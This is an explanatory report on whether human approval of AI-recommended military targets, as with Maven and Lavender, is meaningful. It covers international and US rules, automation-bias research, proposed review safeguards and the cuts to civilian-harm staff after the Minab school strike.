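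Semi-autonomous weapons don't need the review. The directive defines them as weapons meant to attack only targets an operator has selected. Their software may find, identify and rank possible targets, as long as the operator chooses which ones to attack. The definition doesn't specify how carefully the operator has to choose. A Tomahawk missile aimed at coordinates an officer had approved would be semi-autonomous at most, so the strike on the Minab school would not have needed the review, even if Maven had proposed the target.

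The directive binds the Pentagon's staff, but the defence secretary can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. Under the defence act for 2024, the Pentagon must tell Congress within 30 days if it changes the directive. The act for 2025 also requires regular reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Both duties concern autonomous weapons, so neither requires the Pentagon to tell Congress how long officers take to review Maven's recommendations or how many they reject.

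### Policies that do cover decision support

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and revised it that November. It has a wider scope because, as the State Department explained, military AI includes decision-support systems as well as weapons. States that endorse the declaration agree that they should train people who use such systems, or approve their use, to understand the systems' limits and to "mitigate the risk of automation bias". More than 50 states have endorsed it, but Russia and China have not.

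The declaration isn't legally binding, and its clause on automation bias recommends training. A state could train every operator as recommended and still order them to accept the software's list, as B. said his superiors did with Lavender's.

Britain's 2022 policy on defence AI also applies beyond weapons, requiring clear human responsibility for every AI-enabled system and defined means of human control throughout the system's life. For weapons that identify, select and attack targets, it requires human involvement that suits the context, which can mean supervising the weapon as it operates or setting its limits beforehand. A 2024 directive, JSP 936, turns the policy's principles into instructions for defence ministry staff. But the policy's requirements for responsibility and control don't set a minimum time or standard of evidence for approving a target.

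Of the policies described here, the Israeli military's stated procedure has the strictest wording on recommended targets, requiring an analyst to examine each one independently. If B.'s account is right, that wording was not enough without someone checking how officers applied it.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024, which is binding, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a system's output. The act excludes systems used only for military purposes, so this requirement may apply to a bank's credit-scoring software but not to a targeting program.

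### What the UN experts agreed in September 2026

The most detailed international text comes from a group of government experts working under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. States have discussed autonomous weapons under the CCW since 2014. On 4 September 2026, after three years of drafting, the experts adopted by consensus a report that sets out elements for a possible future instrument. The report creates no new legal duties.

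Its 25th paragraph describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". According to the UN transcript of the session, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained that the description concerns what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. He distinguished systems that choose targets within a category, which meet the description, from attacks on a specific group that the attackers have picked themselves, such as one military formation.

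This distinction leaves out most of the cases in which an officer approves a list of targets. When an officer accepts Maven's recommendation to strike a building and a crew fires a missile at it, people have formally picked the target, whether or not they had any independent reason to pick it.

The word "capable" might still cover some targeting networks. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out that earlier drafts covered only technology that was "functionally integrated" with a weapon. That would exclude a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without it. The final wording covers weapons and components "operating together", which could include sensors and analytical software that contribute much more loosely to an autonomous attack.

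On the chair's reading, a network that could send a target straight to a weapon and fire it is arguably an autonomous weapon system even if its owner requires an officer to approve every strike, because it could attack without that approval. The same software would fall outside the description if only a pilot could release the missile. Palantir says its customers can choose how far to automate, so the classification might depend on which connections an armed force has installed. States have not agreed on this reading, and it would not cover a program that only produces a list of targets.

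### How the wording on automation bias changed

Earlier drafts of the rolling text instructed states to "detect, correct or mitigate" bias. The chair replaced this phrase with "prevent and mitigate", according to Acheson's *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (2026). The version of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), recommends measures to prevent and mitigate automation bias "as much as possible".

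The new wording is stronger in one way, because the "or" in the old wording let states choose the easiest of three tasks. But it no longer mentions detection. To detect automation bias, an armed force has to measure how often its reviewers accept wrong recommendations, but it could claim to prevent the bias after giving everyone an hour of training. Some observers at the consultation also objected that the draft recommended testing, training and legal reviews instead of requiring them.

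Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) doesn't list the automation-bias clause among the deletions made in September, so it may well have survived. The clause is limited in any case, because when a weapon attacks without human approval, there is no approver to defer to it at that moment. The clause could apply to a commander who trusts the weapon too much when deciding to launch it, but not to analysts who use a separate program to choose targets.

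### What the experts removed

The final report affirms that compliance with the law requires human involvement, and it restricts systems that can't comply. Human Rights Watch says that Russia, the United States and others weakened the rest of it. The report no longer refers to ethical considerations or to the design and development of weapons, and it dropped the words predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

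Hankyoreh 21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in a South Korean news magazine, compares the June draft with the final report and quotes the arguments behind several deletions:

| Deleted from the June draft | Argument for deleting it | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| States should be able to predict, trust, trace and explain how a weapon works | Russia, India and Israel found terms such as "explainability" unclear. Türkiye said nobody can demand absolute predictability from a learning system | Pakistan said it wanted predictable weapons, not absolute predictability. Italy said traceability and explainability help people to find bias and prevent unintended attacks |
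| A ban on using a weapon if attackers can't anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires | Israel said the law requires a reasonable assessment of expected harm, not advance knowledge of a weapon's effects. The United States said another clause already covered the point | Austria said the clause reflected existing law and that no state had objected to it before |

The draft's second clause asked commanders to anticipate a weapon's effects only as far as the law already requires, though Israel was right that they can't foresee everything a weapon will do. The ICRC (2026) had urged states in August to keep the draft's prohibitions.

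The experts also dropped a limit on the number of attacks a weapon could make by itself. The December 2025 draft had included it along with limits on the type of target, the area and the duration. Nobody had proposed a similar limit for decision-support systems, such as a maximum number of targets that one reviewer may approve in a shift.

The chair also removed a clause against manufacturing, acquiring or transferring autonomous weapons that can't comply with the law. He explains why in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the meeting on 3 September. Some states thought "shall" sounded like treaty language, while "should" might weaken duties they already had.

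### "Human judgement and control" or "control and human judgement"?

The June draft said that using these weapons lawfully requires "human judgement and control". The final text has "control and human judgement", in which "human" may no longer describe the control. States spent much of the last week arguing about the word order, and Portugal and Pakistan were among those that wanted the original.

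Hankyoreh 21 reports that Pakistan had explained the terms "judgement" and "control" a year earlier. Judgement means deciding whether a target is lawful, whether the expected civilian harm is excessive and whether the attacker has taken feasible precautions. Control is the power to act on those decisions by starting, stopping or changing an attack. B. had some control because he could reject a name, but his instructions left little room for judgement.

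Türkiye put on record that neither term creates a legal standard beyond existing law, and that the text doesn't require constant human control over every phase of a weapon's use. It also opposed using the group's work as a step towards a binding treaty. Russia agreed that human control is important but said each state should decide what form it takes, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting held the following week. If other states interpret the text the same way, a state could define a 20-second check as sufficient control.

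### The review conference

The next decision was up to the CCW's review conference in Geneva, which ended on 21 November 2026. Support for a treaty had been growing. In August, the United Nations and the ICRC jointly repeated their call for binding rules, saying that "the risks have intensified" (ABC News, *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*). By September, 76 states backed negotiations, and 70 of them could vote as members of the convention. During the conference, campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one.

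The convention works by consensus, however, so any of its 128 members can block a decision. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law covers autonomous technology. The conference gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument. States will decide afterwards whether it should be binding.

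*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the mandate was weakened on the final night of talks. Supporters of a treaty first gave up the word "protocol", which would have meant a binding text. At around 2 a.m., they proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both parts. By 3:30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

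Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called the result a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. The result commits states to drafting a text for the first time, but Russia and the United States can still block a binding one in 2028. Løvold, who favours a treaty, concludes that states will have to pursue it elsewhere. States did this with landmines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008. Such a treaty could set an example, but it would not bind countries that stayed out, and neither the United States nor Russia joined the landmine or cluster bomb treaties.

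No state can veto a General Assembly resolution, but resolutions on such matters don't bind states. In November 2025 the Assembly's disarmament committee voted 156 to 5, with eight abstentions, for a resolution that called on the experts to finish their work with a view to future negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against.

### Who wants rules for decision support?

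The instruments differ in what they require of someone who approves a target that software has recommended:

| Instrument | Force | Does it cover decision support? | Requirement for the approver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Binds the Pentagon, which can change it | Only as part of a weapon | Select the target |
| Political Declaration (2023) | Not binding | Yes | Receive training, including on automation bias |
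| British policy (2022) | Internal policy | Yes | Operate under clear responsibility and defined control |
| Israeli procedure, as the military describes it | Internal rules | Yes | Examine each target independently |
| UN experts' report (2026) | Not binding | Mostly not | None for a separate program that only recommends targets |

In *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”*, a 2026 paper from a European policy institute, Küsters and Conradie argue that human oversight now meets the human-in-the-loop requirement in name, but that incentives, automation bias, political pressure and opaque software undermine it. The account of Lavender supports their argument, because the system's use would have complied with a rule that required only that a person approve each strike.

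Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, shares Article 36's concern about decision support. When the review conference ended, its director warned about autonomous weapons technology "including AI in the targeting cycle", Løvold reports.

Governments have begun to discuss the subject outside the CCW. SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, dates the wider interest in military AI to 2023, when a series of international summits on its responsible use began. At the third summit, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the closing principles, and the United States and China did not. In June the United Nations held its first meeting on AI in the military domain, including its use in targeting and decision-making. Klare (2026) reports that the three-day exchange was informal and that the United States did not attend.

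The objections to a treaty on autonomous weapons would also apply to rules on decision support. Russia sees no convincing case for new restrictions and thinks the technology can reduce harm. Decision support is also hard to define, because the same platform may recommend targets and plan fuel deliveries. The CCW regulates weapons, and many states would say that a database isn't a weapon. Supporters of a treaty also have a tactical reason to leave decision support out, since including it would give opponents more to object to.

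These are good reasons not to stretch the definition of an autonomous weapon to cover every military database, but weaker reasons to have no rule, because a state could regulate target approval without defining the software. Existing law already requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, so the argument that it is enough is partly right. But neither that duty nor the new texts give an inspector a standard for how much time, evidence or authority an approver needs.

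### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In the United States, the 2026 argument about human decisions began when Anthropic refused to drop its contract limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical for national defence, but that current models were not reliable enough to run them. The Pentagon insisted on the right to use the models for any lawful purpose. It then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which also threatened the company's business with military contractors.

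A developer knows how its model fails and can reasonably refuse uses the model is unfit for. The Pentagon could reasonably answer that elected governments should decide how to fight, and that no commander should have to wonder during a war whether a supplier will object.

Anthropic's limit on fully autonomous weapons was almost the same as the one set by the diplomats in Geneva, and it would not have kept Claude out of targeting. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, reports that American forces used Claude within Maven for intelligence assessments, strike planning and battlefield simulations during the war with Iran. As long as a person approved the strikes, this was not a fully autonomous weapon.

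OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon at the end of February. Under the wording OpenAI published, its models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. This clause may forbid little, because the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate" judgment and allows some weapons to attack without approval. The Pentagon can also change its policy. Contractual limits can still be useful if the government has no equally good supplier, but Maven's users had moved to other models by September.

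### Congress and the growth of Maven

In March 2026 the Pentagon decided to make Maven a program of record, which gives a project its own place in the long-term budget. That decision doesn't bring Maven under the special review in Directive 3000.09. The directive will apply to any autonomous weapons that the Pentagon's new Autonomous Warfare Command uses.

Members of Congress have proposed turning parts of the policy into law. Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act, introduced in March, would forbid the Pentagon from killing with autonomous weapons unless a person authorises it. It would also bar the use of AI to launch nuclear weapons or carry out domestic mass surveillance. If passed, the act would be harder to change than a directive. It would also be stricter, because it would require authorisation instead of "appropriate" judgment, but an officer who approved a target in 20 seconds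 would still meet that requirement.

Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). A law that addressed their warning would have to regulate the review itself as well as require approval.

### What Washington and Beijing said in November

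Presidents Trump and Xi discussed military AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America, in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), notes that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. In its account, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", and Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details.

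In an earlier agreement, from November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That commitment isn't legally binding either, but it is clearer and limited to one decision. Both governments included it in their published accounts, so each can quote the other's words.

Bessent's version covers far more decisions, but without a text nobody can tell whether "involved" means choosing a target, approving it or being able to stop the attack. The word is broad enough to cover B., who was involved in every decision he described. If the two governments write the agreement down, they will have to choose between that word and a more specific duty that one of them might refuse.

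## What reduces error and deference in practice?

An officer can be involved in every decision to strike and still have little chance of catching a mistake. Changes to the screen, procedure and training could improve that chance. Nobody appears to have published a trial of any of these changes on working targeting staff, so most of the evidence comes from studies of doctors and of people recruited online.

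### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

Analysts could record their own judgement before the software shows them its answer. They would open an image or file with the software's label and score hidden, then enter "military", "civilian" or "can't tell" with a reason.

Psychologists call interruptions of this kind cognitive forcing functions. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports an experiment in which 150 adults in Spain judged whether defendants were guilty and received wrong advice from a supposed AI system. Those who gave their own verdict first were more accurate than those who saw the advice first. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes an earlier study in which forcing functions reduced overreliance more than explanations did. But participants often found the most effective versions frustrating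 or cumbersome, so a hurried commander might want to switch them off.

Forcing functions also don't always work. In a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, three forcing methods failed to reduce the bias caused by AI recommendations. The failure was clearest among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. *AI Watchdog* (2026), which cites this study in its review of such trials, still describes forcing functions as more reliable than explanations for single decisions.

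In targeting, hiding a tool's score from analysts may not hide its advice. If analysts see only files the tool has marked, they already know its answer, so they would also need to see some files it passed over. Analysts may also have picked up the tool's biases from working with it. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports that, in simulated medical diagnoses, people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after it stopped advising them. And if a file contains only a name and a score, hiding the score leaves analysts no evidence to judge.

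### A source the tool did not use

Reviewers can use an independent source to find mistakes that they could not see in the tool's own evidence, but only if they are willing to consult it. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem unaided. Analysts will probably check an image less often if they have to request it from another agency than if it appears beside the recommendation. For the Minab school, the screen could have shown a recent satellite image and the school's website next to the old label.

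Checking a target against several sources requires buying and updating the data and finding out whether the sources are independent. Two databases may have copied the same entry, and two reports may rest on the same intercepted call. An enemy could also list a barracks as a school on a public map. Someone should therefore investigate when sources conflict, but the conflict should not automatically remove the target from the list.

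### Showing doubt and the age of the data

*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites research finding that people rely less on an AI's wrong answers when it expresses uncertainty, although the effect depends on the wording. A confidence score helps only if it matches the tool's accuracy. For example, displaying the inflated scores from the US Air Force's experimental program would have made deference worse.

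The age of the evidence is easier to establish. If 2 percent of military sites changed use each year, a label based on a two-year-old image would be wrong about 4 percent of the time, and one based on a ten-year-old image about 18 percent. The screen should show the date of the newest image that supports the label, because the date of the last review can mislead. Staff reviewed the Minab building several times without correcting its record.

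Warnings are easy to add, but people learn to ignore them when they appear too often. *Who Does What?* cites "alert fatigue" among physicians, as well as research in which forcing functions made automation bias worse.

### Blocking targets with expired intelligence

Officials in the Minab case reportedly bypassed warnings about old data. A block would be harder to ignore, because once the evidence for a target had expired, the software would not pass the target on until someone attached new evidence. The expiry date would depend on the target. A naval base might need a new image every few months, while a rocket crew's position could be out of date within an hour.

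Tesla tried something similar with its driver-assistance software after recalling two million cars in December 2023. An update made the alerts more prominent and suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita wrote in 2024 that it was not yet clear whether the changes worked. Nobody has published a test of an equivalent suspension in targeting.

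Commanders would need an override for emergencies, preferably one that records a senior officer's name and reason. They would also have to stop staff from renewing a record without looking at it. Requiring a new image and a second person's confirmation would help but slow each renewal.

### Minimum review times

A minimum review time removes the incentive to rush, and it requires fewer analysts than it might seem. Al-Monitor (2026) cites a CSIS estimate that American strikes on Iran settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks. At 20 minutes per target, reviewing them would take 100 to 167 hours a day, or 9 to 14 analysts working 12-hour shifts. Three analysts could have reviewed the first day's 1,000 targets in less than ten days, and staff had weeks to prepare. A force with more than 100,000 Maven users can probably assign that many analysts.

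The workload rises if reviewers must also examine proposals they end up rejecting. At 5,000 proposals a day, the force would need about 139 analysts or have to propose fewer targets. The force would also need an exception for attacks already under way.

A minimum review time can't ensure that officers consider the evidence, since an officer could wait 20 minutes without opening the file. Supervisors would have to combine the minimum with a log of the evidence each reviewer opened.

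### Training in how the tool fails

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita recommend qualification standards for users. A useful standard for targeting staff would require them to find known errors in old case files, such as a shared phone or an outdated building label. A general AI course wouldn't necessarily teach them to do this.

Experience with the task isn't enough protection against error and deference. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

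| Radiologists | Mammograms rated correctly before the effect of wrong advice | With wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Other research suggests that experts are less prone to automation bias on tasks that fit their work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reports that nine studies found automation bias and four did not. All four used experts on such tasks, and most of the studies that did find bias in such experts found only weak bias. But the radiologists were also experts doing a familiar task, so an armed force can't assume that its analysts will resist wrong advice.

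A one-day course for all 100,000 Maven users would take 800,000 working hours, but only those who propose, check or approve targets need the full course. They would need to repeat it each time the model changes.

### How to measure a reviewer

Dratsch and colleagues' method could also work in a targeting exercise. Supervisors would add false targets to a set of real ones and count how many each reviewer refused. If a reviewer refused 42 of 60 false targets, the estimated catch rate would be 70 percent, with a plausible range of about 57 to 80 percent. If the same reviewer also refused 5 percent of the real targets, a list that was 10 percent wrong before review would be about 3.4 percent wrong afterward.

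False targets planted to test reviewers must resemble the tool's real mistakes, or the test will overstate how many errors reviewers catch. They should also be rare, so that reviewers don't look harder than they do at work. Airport security services insert fake images of weapons into X-ray scans of real luggage. In a live military system, a planted target could get someone killed if it reached a weapon, so it is safer to run these tests in exercises and on old files.

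Refusal rates are easy to collect, and they set an upper limit on how many errors a reviewer caught. If an audit shows that about 100 of 1,000 proposals are wrong and a reviewer refuses only 10, the reviewer has caught at most 10 percent of the errors. If refusals also fell from 120 to 10 over a month while the share of wrong proposals stayed the same, the review has probably become a formality.

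Commanders shouldn't turn the refusal rate into a quota, which officers could meet by crossing out names at random.

### How to measure a list

An audit of a random sample can estimate the wrong share without checking every entry. Suppose staff check 300 randomly chosen entries from a long list and find no errors. If 1 percent of the list were wrong, each chosen entry would have a 99 percent chance of being right, and the chance of finding no errors would be:

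0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

If the auditors find no errors in a sample of 300 entries, they can be about 95 percent confident that less than 1 percent of all entries are wrong, because a sample with no errors would occur less than 5 percent of the time if the share were 1 percent or more. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit after a sample with no errors is three divided by the sample size, so showing that the share is below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 entries with no errors. If the auditors find three errors in 300, the upper limit is about 2.6 percent.

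Checking 300 entries at two hours each would take 600 hours, or 50 twelve-hour shifts, which is feasible for a list of tens of thousands. If the auditors recognise only half of the wrong entries, finding none in 300 shows only that less than about 2 percent of the list is wrong. The result no longer applies once someone changes the cut-off, the model or the definition of a fighter.

Auditors should also separately sample entries near the cut-off. In the invented city, people who scored exactly seven made up 27 percent of the list but 70 percent of its errors.

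A good audit result doesn't show which names are still wrong. If 1 percent of a list of 37,000 names is wrong, that is still 370 people. Commanders should therefore use an audit to find where staff need to check more. With Lavender, an audit was reportedly used as a reason to check less.

### Why the truth is hard to establish in war

Auditors need to know which entries were wrong. During a war they usually can't visit the site or question neighbours, and a strike may destroy the documents and phones that would show whether an entry was right. If they use the same intercepts as the analysts who made the list, they will repeat its mistakes. Refusals are even harder to judge, because the military may never learn whether a man it spared was a fighter.

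The military's own damage reviews could provide some answers. *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Cohen's July 2026 CNN report, describes a three-stage process. The first two stages cover basic questions, such as whether the weapon hit the intended target. In the third, analysts normally review all relevant images and intelligence. In the Minab case, staff completed the first two stages within a week, but by early July nobody had ordered analysts to start the third.

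A US official told CNN the separate investigation was meant to replace the third stage. CNN's sources said both could have happened at once. They also said Central Command had let the investigators interview only a handful of officers, although the information could have helped commanders still attacking Iran avoid similar mistakes.

Hudson objects that no American rule requires a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm. Pausing all strikes would disrupt operations and might encourage an enemy to invent casualties. A narrower rule could suspend strikes only on targets that share the suspected fault. After Minab, it would have covered fixed sites with old database entries, which auditors can often check against satellite images without entering the country.

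### What Central Command changed after Minab

Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir had made dozens of changes to Maven. According to The Yeshiva World's summary, the platform can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. The military has added more public information and strengthened the procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike. The reported changes don't include a block on expired records.

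The new check fixes a weakness in the older procedure that Albergotti described, in which a person had to notice something odd before requesting a detailed comparison of images. Maven can now flag a target before anyone notices a problem. But staff may also come to treat an unflagged target as verified, and so defer to the check instead of the recommendation.

Whether that does harm depends on how good the check is. Suppose 20 of 1,000 old targets have changed use, and reviewers working alone would catch 10 of them. For the table, we assume that the reviewers confirm every correct flag and that the machine's misses are no harder for them to catch than other errors.

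| Changed sites flagged by the machine | Missed if people still review every target | Missed if people review only flagged targets |
|---|---|---|
| None (no machine check) | 10 | Not applicable |
| 40% | 6 | 12 |
| 80% | 2 | 4 |

If a machine check leads people to stop looking at the targets it does not flag, it will reduce errors only if it catches a larger share of them than human review alone, and will add errors if it catches a smaller share. Central Command has not published the share that either catches, but it could find out by having analysts recheck a random sample of targets that Maven did not flag.

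False alarms also matter. If the check flagged 16 of the 20 changed sites and 5 percent of the other 980, it would produce 49 false alarms, and only about one flag in four would be right. Staff under pressure might start to dismiss the flags.

Maven still can't correct the military's main databases, so each flag will be lost, like the 2019 note about the school, unless someone acts on it. Senator Kaine's office (2026) asked in a letter what formal procedures analysts have for reporting concerns and for getting a target reviewed afterwards. More than two dozen senators had already requested a plan of specific corrective actions in a July letter published by Senator Schiff's office (2026).

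Admiral Cooper sent his forces a memo on 26 May about their duty to protect civilians. Breaking Defense's *In memo to CENTCOM leaders, Cooper warns of duty to protect civilians* (2026) reports that it told them to use judgement before every strike. His spokesman called it a "general reminder". A reminder may influence attitudes, but it doesn't give a reviewer more time or a newer image.

### The civilian-harm staff

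The Pentagon formalised a programme in 2022 to reduce civilian harm and investigate reports of it. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, writes that the plan included mapping in real time where civilians were. Some staff also acted as a "red team" that argued against proposed strikes. Yee-Kuang Heng, writing about decisions to go to war, similarly recommends giving people a formal role in challenging assumptions, along with education and audit trails.

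By the start of the war with Iran, Defense Secretary Hegseth had cut the civilian-protection programme from nearly 200 people to about two dozen, according to a ProPublica investigation that Defense One republished as *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026). Central Command had asked to keep all 16 of its specialists and said it needed at least nine, but it was left with one. Senators have put Central Command's original number of specialists at ten. Senator Luján's office (2026) published a letter saying that the cuts also removed specialists from the teams that develop targets.

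Central Command had warned in a memo that cutting the staff would increase the risk of "target misidentification". Every commander Hegseth consulted rejected closing the programme, although nine accepted a 65 percent cut as the least bad of three options. The Army's acting secretary called the programme redundant.

At 400 targets a day, one specialist working 12 hours would have less than two minutes for each, while 16 sharing the work would have almost half an hour. They wouldn't need to examine every target equally, but one person could do little more than look at a few. Specialists can also provide the independent check that software users need, because they look for signs of civilian life while targeting analysts look for signs of the enemy.

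In April 2026 the Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, proposed restoring the programme with 70 full-time staff. It had cost about $80 million before the cuts. At the same average cost per person, 70 staff would cost about $28 million, far less than Maven's contract ceiling of more than $1 billion, though that ceiling covers several years.

The case for restoring the staff rests mainly on commanders' experience and the staff's low cost. Nobody has published a measurement of how many deaths the staff prevented, and the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank just as it was becoming fully operational. It had given basic training to 212 people from the military commands and other agencies, Turse reports. Its nine remaining staff can't investigate major incidents such as Minab, according to two defence officials.

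The centre has been developing an AI assistant to speed up its assessments. The assistant could help nine people read more reports, but they might then overlook a civilian death because it was left out of a summary. Supervisors could test for this by giving them old files on confirmed deaths and counting how many of the deaths they find.
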